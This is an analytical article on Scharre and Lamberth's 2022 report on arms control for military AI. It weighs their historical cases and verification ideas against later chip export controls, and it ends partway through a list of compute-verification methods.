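# Scharre and Lamberth's "Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" (2022)

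## The report and its test for when arms control works

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) is a report by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth on whether states could agree to restrict military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, released it on 12 October 2022. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because the technology is so widely available, but that states may be able to prohibit or regulate particular uses. Much of the report covers past attempts to limit weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the missile treaties of the Cold War. From this history, they draw a two-part test for arms control: whether states want a limit (its desirability) and whether the limit can last (its feasibility).

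Campaigners and sceptics had been arguing about AI arms control for years when Scharre and Lamberth wrote their report. The campaigners, the best known of which is the coalition Stop Killer Robots, wanted bans on AI-enabled weapons, above all autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The sceptics held that nobody can control a general-purpose technology that civilians develop for civilian purposes. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, warned in 2019 that AI arms control might not be possible. Scharre and Lamberth accept the sceptics' description of AI but think states may still be able to limit some of its military uses. Industrial-age states, for example, tried to give up poison gas without giving up chemistry, and had some success.

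Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan and has worked at the Pentagon, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was director of studies at CNAS when the report came out. Lamberth had been an associate fellow in the centre's technology and national security programme. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, funded part of the work. Many of the ideas come from Scharre's 2020 doctoral thesis at King's College London, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, about the danger that such weapons might destabilise a crisis. He and Lamberth took the thesis's division of arms control into stages and much of its reasoning about verification, complicated rules and new technologies, and applied them to military AI in general.

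CNAS published the report's main text on its website and put the appendices of case histories in a PDF. Scharre and Lamberth also posted the full version on arXiv, a public server for research papers. In spring 2023 they published a shorter adaptation, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Texas National Security Review*. They cut the review of earlier scholarship and the case appendices, and added new evidence on why armies follow rules in war. Their largest addition concerns compute, the chips and data centres on which AI systems run. In the report, restricting compute is one of four ideas for checking compliance. By the time of the article, OpenAI had released GPT-4 and the US government had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Lamberth and Scharre now called shaping the technology itself the most important step open to the United States and its allies, and set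 out a six-part American strategy for it, including export controls, the tracking of chips and rules for large training runs. Much of the article is therefore about limits that one side imposes on the other, while the report is mostly about limits that rivals accept together.

### What counts as arms control, and as success

Scharre and Lamberth define arms control as agreements among states over the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons, or of their features, applications and delivery systems. An agreement may be a treaty, customary law that develops from what states do over time, a non-binding document, or a tacit understanding. All of these are rare. States need trust to reach them, and trust is scarcest in the rivalries and wars where limits would help most. Monitoring might build some trust, but a state that opens its forces to inspection may also expose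 their weak points.

Limits can act at four points in a weapon's life:

- Access to the technology. A nonproliferation regime, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tries to stop the underlying technology from spreading.
- Possession. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions leave the technology alone and forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon.
- Quantity. Arms-limitation treaties, such as New START between the United States and Russia, permit the weapon and cap the numbers.
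- Use in war. Some rules leave arsenals as they are and forbid armies to use a weapon, either altogether or in certain circumstances.

The chip controls in the 2023 article belong with the nonproliferation regimes because they rest on an understanding among suppliers (the United States, Japan and the Netherlands) and do not need the consent of the state they target.

"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" counts an attempt at arms control as a success when it restrains which weapons states develop, how many they build, or how they deploy or use them. Restraint counts even without a treaty, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs, but a signed treaty that changes nothing is a failure. Success also comes in degrees. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are among the most successful on record despite violations, and some treaties worked for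 years before politics or technology overtook them.

This standard is sensible but hard to apply. A state may forgo a weapon because an agreement restrains it or because it never much wanted the weapon, and the two cases look the same from outside. The problem matters here because Scharre and Lamberth also find that most successful bans cover weapons of limited military use.

### The two models behind the test

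Scharre and Lamberth based their test on the work of two legal scholars. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined more than a dozen kinds of weapon to find what made some easier to regulate than others. He identified six criteria. He thought effectiveness may matter most, whether it means reaching enemies no other weapon can reach or winning wars outright. Novelty can help or hinder regulation, since states have accepted early limits on some new weapons and fought them on others. Deployment is the extent to which armies already have the weapon, and it makes states resist a ban, though less often a rule about use. Medical compatibility is whether field hospitals can treat the wounds. States more readily give up weapons whose wounds can't be treated, such as those that leave fragments x-rays miss. Disruptiveness is a weapon's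 power to upset a military or social order, and notoriety is its reputation with the public.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) looked only at bans and found eight traits that seem to help them succeed. Four concern the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, is ineffective, or armies have other ways to achieve the same end. The other four concern the ban and its context: the prohibition is clear and narrow, earlier rules cover similar weapons, the public and campaign groups care, and enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon.

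Both scholars applied their models to autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, judged that a widely ratified treaty was unlikely soon. Crootof expected a ban to fail and recommended regulation instead.

Scharre and Lamberth describe their own version as "slightly revised". The revision is larger than that suggests. Watts looks almost entirely at the weapon, and three of his six criteria end up under desirability and none under feasibility, which owes more to Crootof. Capacity to comply and reciprocity stand in neither list. The correspondence is roughly this:

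| Factor in the 2022 test | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Effectiveness; other means to the same end |
| Perceived horribleness | Medical compatibility; disruptiveness | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects |
| Clarity | None | Clear and narrow prohibition |
| Capacity to comply | None | None |
| Verification | None | Touched on under clarity |
| Number and identity of states | None | State commitment |
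| Reciprocity | None | None |
| Path dependence | None | Prior regulation |
| Time | Novelty; deployment | Touched on under prior regulation |
| No separate factor | Notoriety | Public concern and civil society |

Scharre and Lamberth represent some of their sources loosely. They present Crootof as holding that states are more likely to ban weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Crootof writes that advocates claim this suffering for nearly every weapon they oppose, and that the claim does not much raise the chance that a ban will come about or work, though shocking injuries may help indirectly by arousing the public. Scharre and Lamberth also say that both Crootof and Watts regard effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. Watts does so tentatively, but Crootof declines to discuss the relative weight of the traits she identifies, and she comes closest to ranking them when she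 calls the commitment of states the best indicator.

Watts treats disruptiveness as an especially strong sign that regulation will fail, because the powerful keep trying to suppress disruptive weapons and rarely succeed. Scharre and Lamberth count it towards a weapon's horribleness, and so as a reason for wanting control. Both can be right, because a weapon that threatens the existing order frightens the people at the top of it and is worth having for the same reason. Disruptiveness counts both for and against control, so it helps little in predicting whether control will succeed.

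The new model does not list public campaigning as a separate factor, though both earlier models do. Campaigning could be counted as part of horribleness, since it changes how people perceive a weapon. The omission still matters for AI because, of Crootof's eight traits, she found that only public campaigning, in this case against "killer robots", clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Desirability: military value against horribleness

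Desirability is a balance between a state's wish to keep a weapon and its wish to deny the weapon to its enemies. The reason to keep it is its military value, which is high if the weapon works well, provides access or a capability that nothing else does, or decides battles. Scharre and Lamberth call military value the most important influence on desirability because states want security above all. Their usual example is nuclear weapons.

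The other side of the test is what the report calls perceived horribleness, which covers several kinds of objection to a weapon. The weapon may cause cruel injuries, such as wounds from glass shards that surgeons cannot find by x-ray. Its users may be unable to confine the harm to soldiers, as with bombs dropped on cities. It may threaten stability by tempting states to strike first in a crisis or by setting off a costly arms race, like the naval one that the Washington treaty of 1922 tried to stop. It may also threaten the social order, which is how armoured knights saw the crossbow. These objections come from different people with different interests, and the test groups them only because each gives some state a reason to want the weapon gone.

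### Feasibility: clarity, compliance, verification and numbers

States may badly want a limit and still fail to keep it. The first requirement for keeping one is clarity. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for a simple, conspicuous line on which adversaries can coordinate with little or no communication, and Scharre and Lamberth's model of such a line is "no gas". Rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others tend to break down in war. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge exceptions, such as the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, whose complicated rules worked for a time. But only two parties had to agree to those treaties, and the rules governed what they built and deployed in peacetime. Strength in one factor can evidently make up for weakness in another.

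Capacity to comply means that armed forces must be able to fight while obeying the rule. Submarine crews, for instance, could not safely surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship. Scharre and Lamberth add that governments control their forces imperfectly, and that a limit is hard to maintain if a lost bomber crew can break it by mistake.

Verification covers any means by which states learn whether others are complying. Weapons that a state can build in secret may call for formal inspections, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. For others, satellite photographs and ordinary intelligence may be enough, and several lasting agreements have no provisions for inspection. The report's test requires sufficient transparency, however states achieve it.

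The number of states matters because every additional party makes agreement harder. That number can be small because military power sits with a few countries, as in the Cold War, or because only a few can obtain the technology, as with long-range ballistic missiles. Which states join also matters. Scharre and Lamberth quote Crootof's point that a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon do not.

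### Reciprocity, path dependence and time

Reciprocity is restraint that each side keeps up because it expects the other to answer a violation in kind. Scharre and Lamberth place it under desirability, because it keeps a state wanting the limit once fighting has begun. They argue that fear of reprisal, not international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war, and that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it holds. The report supports this with examples. The article cites firmer evidence, a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. In their summary, violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, although domestic institutions in democracies made continued compliance somewhat more likely. Treaties still helped enemies agree on what restraint meant.

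Reciprocity also connects the two halves of the test. A state cannot respond to a violation it cannot detect, so poor verification makes a limit both less desirable and harder to maintain.

Path dependence means that new limits tend to succeed where earlier limits on similar weapons exist, as when the old revulsion against poison helped bring about bans on chemical weapons. It can produce odd results, such as soldiers being forbidden to use riot-control gas on an enemy even though police may use it on a crowd.

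Every other factor can change over time. A weapon can gain military value, as aircraft did, or stigma, as gas did. States don't know how useful or how terrible a new weapon will be, and they are likely to guess wrong about the details of its development. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect early rules to last longer when they address a weapon's purpose, as the ban on lasers designed to blind does, rather than its technical specifications.

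### A test without weights

Scharre and Lamberth attach no weights, scales or thresholds to the factors in their test. They do say that military value matters most to desirability, and that arms control has the best chance when desirability and feasibility are both high. Most of the interesting cases are mixed, and the test gives no rule for which consideration prevails when a weapon is both very useful and very horrible. They say that for most states the suffering gas causes, together with the fear of retaliation, outweighs its military advantage, and that with nuclear weapons military value has prevailed. That is plausible, but the evidence for how states weighed these considerations is largely what the states then did. Scharre and Lamberth also rely on some perceptions they can't explain, and concede that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser should be worse than killing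 him.

The test helps analysts organise their judgement but has no rule for weighing the factors. Two analysts could agree about every factor for a proposed limit on AI and still disagree about whether the limit would hold. The earlier models have the same gap, and Watts says that "some balancing is required".

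## What the historical cases show

Scharre and Lamberth base their test on case histories that run from ancient Hindu law codes to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rely most on a comparison between poison gas and city bombing in the Second World War. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas and bombers that could reach each other's cities, and both dreaded gas and city bombing. Neither used gas on the battlefield during the war, but they refrained from bombing each other's cities for only about a year.

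### Gas in two wars

An earlier ban on gas had failed. The Hague declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, yet Germany fired shells filled with irritants at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops the following January. Neither attack had any effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Scharre and Lamberth write that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops and that others fled in panic. Germany did little to exploit the gap in the line, partly because its soldiers were reluctant to walk into the gas. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered projectiles, not canisters. Britain released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells openly.

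Gas did little to decide the First World War. The armies fired 66 million gas shells, but gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's 17 million dead. Scharre and Lamberth think this experience explains most of the difference in gas use between the two world wars. In 1915 governments did not know how well gas would work, the front had not moved for months, and Germany feared that France would use gas first. By 1939 governments knew that gas would provoke retaliation without producing a breakthrough. Britain did plan to use gas against occupied ports if Germany invaded, since dockworkers there had no masks, but it expected explosives to work better on the beaches.

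The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had renewed the ban, and many states joined on condition that it would lapse if an enemy used gas on them. The exceptions involved victims who could not retaliate in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons, and Germany used it for mass murder in the Holocaust. Schelling, whose idea of the focal point Scharre and Lamberth adopt, thought the simplicity of "no gas" also mattered. A rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies have no way to settle during a war.

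### How the limits on bombing cities failed

Britain, France and Germany made a similar promise about cities when the Second World War broke out, agreeing to President Roosevelt's request that they renounce the bombing of civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the Hague rules of 1907 protected only undefended towns. Poland had little ability to retaliate, and Hitler was far more careful with Britain, which could bomb Germany in return.

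The limit then broke down in stages. Britain at first bombed only ships. After German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam in May 1940 (allied newspapers reported 30,000), Britain began to attack oil, rail and industrial targets in German cities, with aircraft too inaccurate to spare the houses nearby. German orders for the air war on Britain still listed only military targets, and Hitler reserved decisions on terror raids for himself. On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler publicly vowed to eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

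Scharre and Lamberth point to the kind of limit each side had to keep to explain why restraint held for gas but not for bombing cities. They do not think law or public revulsion explains the difference, because both also counted against bombing. A rule that allows bombing a factory but not the next street is a matter of degree, and no bomber force in 1940 could follow it reliably. Gas stayed in depots under central control, so a tired crew's navigation error could not start a gas war.

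The comparison is a good one because the governments, the war, and the ability to retaliate were the same in both cases, but it does not isolate the effect of clarity. Gas was also easier to control than bombing and easier to do without, since both countries needed bombers for other work. The accident that started the bombing campaign does not fully explain the difference either. Scharre and Lamberth mention isolated uses of gas by German and Polish troops in Poland, possibly unauthorised or accidental, that passed almost unnoticed and did not lead to a gas war.

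Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, argues that the answer lies in each military service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. If an accident involves a kind of warfare their service favours, officers treat it as proof of enemy intent and press for more, but they play it down if it involves a kind they dislike. Britain's air force fits this account well. Between the wars it had built long-range bombers on the theory that raids on cities would break civilian morale, so it had little reason to dismiss the London raid as a navigational error. Clarity and military culture both fit the outcome, and one pair of cases isn't enough to choose between them.

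The episode also complicates what Scharre and Lamberth write about reciprocity. Fear of reprisal protected London and Berlin for months. After the mistake, the same readiness to retaliate spread the bombing, because each side believed it was only responding to the other's attacks. Reciprocity preserves a limit when both sides can tell a violation from an accident, which they could not do when cities were bombed at night.

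### Submarines, lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The old law of naval warfare set a clear rule that submarines could not obey. It required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see to the crew's safety, but a submarine had no room for survivors. Britain made compliance harder in the First World War by arming its merchant ships and instructing them to ram surfaced submarines. Germany alternated between attack and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare. The naval powers wrote the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to observe the rule, but Germany began to loosen it within weeks. The United States dropped it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

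Legro's evidence suggests that explanation is incomplete. On 3 September 1939, a clear evening, the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Its captain had orders to spare passenger ships and was in no danger. Legro traces the sinking to a submarine corps that trained its crews to attack but hardly trained them to tell targets apart. By his account, Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction by October, while Britain didn't do the same to Germany until the spring of 1940. British submarines were just as vulnerable on the surface, so the rule was impractical for both navies, but the German navy, which was keener to sink merchant ships, broke it first.

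The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has fared much better. It forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind permanently but allows armies to dazzle an enemy temporarily or use lasers for other purposes. Many countries could build a blinding laser, but none has fielded one. This is real restraint, though states give up little because the permitted dazzling lasers serve much the same purpose. Scharre and Lamberth warn in a note that if lasers meant for other uses began to blind soldiers incidentally in a war, deliberate blinding would probably follow soon.

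States first tried a partial rule for land mines. A 1980 protocol allowed mines near towns only if they were close to a military objective or marked off by signs or fences. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and the 2008 cluster munitions convention has the same wording.

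The bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions put their exceptions in the definitions. Mines set off by a vehicle remain legal, even when they carry a device that kills anyone who tampers with them. A weapon that scatters explosives is exempt from the cluster munitions ban if it holds fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can pick out a single target, and can destroy or disable itself. Australia made sure the wording let it keep an artillery shell of this kind. Scharre and Lamberth admire this drafting because it gives the public a simple prohibition and keeps the complications out of sight. But the definitions also exempt some of the weapons that states most wanted to keep, so the treaties may have succeeded as much because states gave up little military capability as because the bans were clear.

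### How much the table can bear

Scharre and Lamberth list their cases in a table in Appendix B, with the type of limit, its legal status, its motive and its outcome. The table has 44 rows. Their verdicts vary in wording, but they fall into six groups:

| Outcome | Rows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful or mostly so | 24 | Geneva Protocol on gas; blinding lasers; Mine Ban Treaty |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows; bombing of undefended cities; submarine rules |
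| Short-lived | 3 | Naval limits between the world wars |
| Collapsed after the Cold War | 3 | Treaties on missile defence, intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe |
| Mixed or partial | 5 | Incendiary weapons; missile exports |
| Unknown | 3 | Hindu rules against poisoned arrows |

These figures don't give a success rate of 24 in 44, because the rows are mostly limits that some authority adopted, and many attempts that came to nothing are missing. There is no row for the air warfare rules of 1923, which no state formally adopted, the general disarmament conference of 1932 or the League of Nations resolution of 1938 against bombing civilians, though the case histories describe all three. The rows are also not independent. Chemical weapons appear in several, and the Outer Space Treaty fills two, while five nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow share one. Six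 of the seven pre-modern rows are not agreements between states. Japan's 250 years with few guns, one of the successes, was a policy of the shogun's government, which faced no foreign enemy and almost no internal one.

A more serious problem is that Scharre and Lamberth use the same cases to suggest the factors and to illustrate them. The table comes from Scharre's thesis, so the same researcher proposed the explanation and judged the outcomes. The three rows on collapsed treaties even include the explanation in the outcome, "collapsed in multipolar world". Yet Scharre and Lamberth themselves attribute the end of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in large part to Russian violations.

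How Scharre and Lamberth classify the cases matters most for the claim that complete bans outlast partial rules. They classify three as regulations of use, covering submarines, land mines and incendiary weapons. Two of these failed and the third had mixed success. But they classify the 1907 limit on bombing as a ban, although in the text they attribute its failure to its being only partial. The other two bans on use that failed were also partial. The popes forbade crossbows only against Christians, and the 1899 declaration covered gas only in projectiles.

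If all three move to the partial column, no complete ban on use in the table failed outright, and the claim looks stronger than Scharre and Lamberth make it. But some of the successful bans are partial too. The 1977 convention on environmental warfare forbids only effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", and the laser protocol depends on what a designer intended. A fair test would require defining a complete ban before looking at the results.

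Scharre and Lamberth's claim that legal status has little or no bearing on success has less support. Of the 37 rows they mark as legally binding, 20 (54 per cent) are successes, compared with four of the other seven (57 per cent). The rates are nearly equal, but if one of those four successes had been a failure, the non-binding rate would be 43 per cent. Three of the four are cases of tacit restraint, over sawback bayonets, anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Historians notice tacit restraint mainly when it works, because failed restraint usually leaves nothing to record.

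The historical cases still support a narrower, useful finding. Rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others repeatedly broke down in war, because each side stretched what was allowed or made mistakes that the other took as deliberate. This finding comes from the details of the cases and does not depend on counting them. The table cannot show how much each factor matters or how likely a new limit is to succeed.

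### Coe and Vaynman's rival explanation

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start with failed attempts at arms control, which the table mostly leaves out. Arming is expensive, so rivals should often be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. A state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy in war.

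Their model has one state that may arm and another that watches it. If the watcher relies on its own spies and satellites, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, k is its cost, and G is what the cheat would gain by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms spending and conflict. The watcher detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ, and δ measures how much both states care about the future. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better detection raises the left side, which makes a deal easier.

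When spies and satellites are not enough, the arming state has to open itself to inspection. Openness raises τ, but it may also improve the watcher's prospects in a war, and past some point the watcher would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum openness needed to deter cheating does not exceed the safe limit. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

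The best evidence comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited their battleships in 1922 and 1930, but they never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide, and the British Admiralty called inspection "clearly unnecessary". Airliners could become bombers and conscripts could become soldiers, so limits on air and land forces needed inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its ministers worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

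This comparison is better controlled than most of Scharre and Lamberth's, because many of the same governments were negotiating over different weapons in the same years. It is also evidence against using a weapon's horribleness to predict whether states will agree to limit it. People feared bombers far more than battleships, but the treaty limited battleships. Scharre and Lamberth can reply that their term "horribleness" includes the danger of a ruinous arms race, but that makes the term so broad that almost any agreement fits.

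Coe and Vaynman's Cold War evidence is more open to dispute. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in the early 1980s, when Washington asked for inspections anywhere at any time and then found it could not accept them itself. The talks succeeded in 1987, after American negotiators limited the most intrusive monitoring to one missile factory, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others. But by then the Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were exaggerating the risk of inspections. A government may judge inspections safer because it wants a treaty, so political will could be a cause of the trade-off as well as a result of it.

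Coe and Vaynman's theory is about building weapons in peacetime. It explains little about gas or city bombing, where the victims knew at once what the enemy had done. It also doesn't explain why agreements end, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the abandonment of the naval treaties to political change in Germany and Japan. Scharre and Lamberth cite Coe and Vaynman's paper on the dangers of transparency but treat verification as one factor among several. The interwar record suggests that verification deserves more weight when agreements limit what states build.

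### Treaties that have weakened since 2022

Several of the table's successes look less secure than they did in 2022. The United States and Russia extended New START, which capped their long-range nuclear forces, for five years in 2021, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, a paper from the think tank CSBA. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have since left the Mine Ban Treaty.

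The test works well for mines. Mines became more valuable to Russia's neighbours after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia had never joined the treaty, so they could not expect restraint in return. Scharre and Lamberth saw this danger, noting that Finland had talked of leaving as early as 2014 and suggesting that many members had given up weapons they were not using anyway. The same reasoning applies to cluster munitions, which Russia was already using in Ukraine when they wrote. They still classed both bans as "generally successful". Five departures from the mine treaty, which had 164 members, do not overturn that verdict, but they are concentrated among the states with the most use for mines.

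New START is a harder case. Scharre and Lamberth warned that China's nuclear build-up could complicate further reductions, because an agreement between two states might no longer be enough. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, suggests a different reason why the number of powers matters. He argues that the Cold War treaties also helped protect American and Soviet dominance against challengers. If he is right, China's rise added a party to the talks and also weakened an interest that the two rivals had shared. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful agreements are impossible when the United States wants stability and its adversaries want to upset the status quo. The Cold War treaties are evidence against such a general claim, since Washington and Moscow had opposed aims then too.

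The test identified the weak points but could not have predicted when the failures would happen. Because it allows for change over time, it can also be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. If New START had survived, the small number of parties would have explained that too. Under Scharre and Lamberth's definition, whether arms control has failed depends on whether the former members of a treaty now build, lay or deploy the weapons they had given up, not on whether the treaty has ended.

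## Which military uses of AI could be limited, and how compliance could be checked

Scharre and Lamberth reject a ban on all military AI because they see AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a submarine. Civilians develop and use AI, so many states and companies already have it. This makes its spread hard to prevent, and a general limit would need many parties. A "no AI" rule would also be less clear than "no gas", because people define AI in different ways and armies will use much of it for maintenance schedules, image processing and other work not directly involving weapons. Scharre and Lamberth compare a general ban to a late nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrial technology, which would have left unclear whether troops could travel on civilian railways.

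The same comparison supports Scharre and Lamberth's answer to sceptics, that industrial-age states did limit some products of general-purpose technologies. Where those limits failed, as with submarines and bombers, states could easily define the weapon and did not need to stop civilians from flying. Scharre and Lamberth even suggest that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with their view that states are reluctant to give up weapons of high military value.

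Scharre and Lamberth's answer refutes the claim that states can never limit a general-purpose technology. But states can see and count each other's submarines, while a missile guided by AI may look exactly like one that isn't. States may find it easier to identify a use of AI to limit than to check compliance.

### Acting early, with little knowledge

Novelty can help or hinder a limit on AI, as Watts found with earlier weapons. Before a weapon enters service, no army depends on it and no part of the bureaucracy has a stake in it, so a state gives up less by renouncing it. But the state can't yet judge what it would be giving up, and governments resist limits on anything that looks especially valuable.

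Scharre and Lamberth think AI's reputation makes its military uses harder to limit. Military leaders who expect AI to change warfare will be reluctant to put any use off limits, even if their spending doesn't match their talk. Those who believe AI systems have superhuman precision may also overlook the ways they could fail. Experience should correct these beliefs, but by then armies may have built the systems into their forces.

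Scharre and Lamberth name three areas where scholars have already looked for dangerous uses of AI: nuclear stability, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. They do not say which is the most promising, and they do not rule out other areas. Within each area, they advise drafting limits narrowly. For example, states restricted bullets designed to explode inside the body, but not other exploding projectiles.

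### Four ways to check compliance

The most direct way to check an AI system is to let outside inspectors examine its software. However, the inspectors might learn how to defeat the system. And if only the code separates a permitted weapon from a forbidden one, a state can change the code after the inspectors leave, and can do so across its whole force much faster than it could build missiles. Scharre and Lamberth mention possible remedies, including continuous monitoring, functions built into the hardware, and methods that verify what a program does without revealing how it works. They consider inspection a weak solution until such methods work.

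States could instead limit physical features that outsiders can see and that are difficult to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload, regardless of the software. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, including those without AI. Cold War negotiators similarly limited whole classes of missile, although their real concern was the nuclear warheads that some of the missiles carried. This approach requires states to give up more military capability than a ban on only the weapon they fear. A ban on all small armed drones, for example, would also cover those that soldiers steer by hand.

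A third approach is to regulate the observable behaviour of AI systems. Navies might agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, or how an armed system should signal that it is about to use force. Each state could write its own software as long as its ships followed the rules. Scharre and Lamberth compare this to the limit on bombing cities, which is a poor precedent because that limit collapsed. Their naval example is more promising because it mainly concerns peacetime and crises, when governments have time to ask whether an incident was a mistake. Such rules still fail where rivals can't observe the behaviour, and a software update can change how a ship acts overnight.

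The last approach is to restrict compute. States could control specialised AI chips through a nonproliferation regime, or track the large collections of chips needed to train advanced systems. Advanced chip production depends on a few suppliers. In 2020 the United States used that dependence to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from 5G chips made in Taiwan with American equipment. Scharre and Lamberth had three doubts about this approach. They didn't know how long AI laboratories could keep increasing their spending on compute, they expected more efficient training to put advanced AI within reach of more people, and they warned that export controls might push rivals to make their own chips.

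### What has happened to chip controls

Buyers are still spending heavily on AI chips. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, the American chip designer Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China alone, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A limit on compute would therefore apply to a large market. Efficiency remains a concern, because any fixed threshold will catch fewer dangerous systems as developers learn to do more with each chip.

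The United States has reversed its policy on China's access to these chips several times since controls began in October 2022, the month the report came out. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI. The US government began considering applications one by one in January 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

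By then China was limiting purchases too. In July, Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) reported that analysts expected Beijing to admit some H200s to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that a limited number had arrived and that Chinese-made chips already dominated the market. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips per buyer, but most of each buyer's chips had to stay outside mainland China.

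These events fit Scharre and Lamberth's warning about rivals producing their own chips, though they don't prove that the controls caused China to do so. China was already expanding its chip industry when the two wrote their paper. If China makes its own chips, US decisions affect it less. A lasting limit on its compute would then need its consent and a way to check compliance.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators'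 measure of chip power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US commerce secretary sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

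Tracking shipments is not enough, because compute can also be rented. The rule requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and it exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts. Someone has to know what a customer is running to apply that exemption. Inspectors under an international agreement would need the same information, and they would have to get it from a rival government's data centres.

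### Checking how chips are used

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tried to work out how states could do this. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered only AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. An inspecting state has to establish that its rival's declared work is what the rival says it is. It also has to establish that there is no undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate methods, or layers:

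- Security features inside the chips could record traces of what the chips do, for confidential analysis. The inspecting state would have to trust the chips' makers, and owners might have to replace insecure chips.
- Devices that both sides have vetted could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. They could be added to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
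- Power meters and other sensors could estimate how much computing a data centre has done. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the declared work on trusted machines and check that the declarations add up to the total.
- The remaining three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal employees and practised liars.

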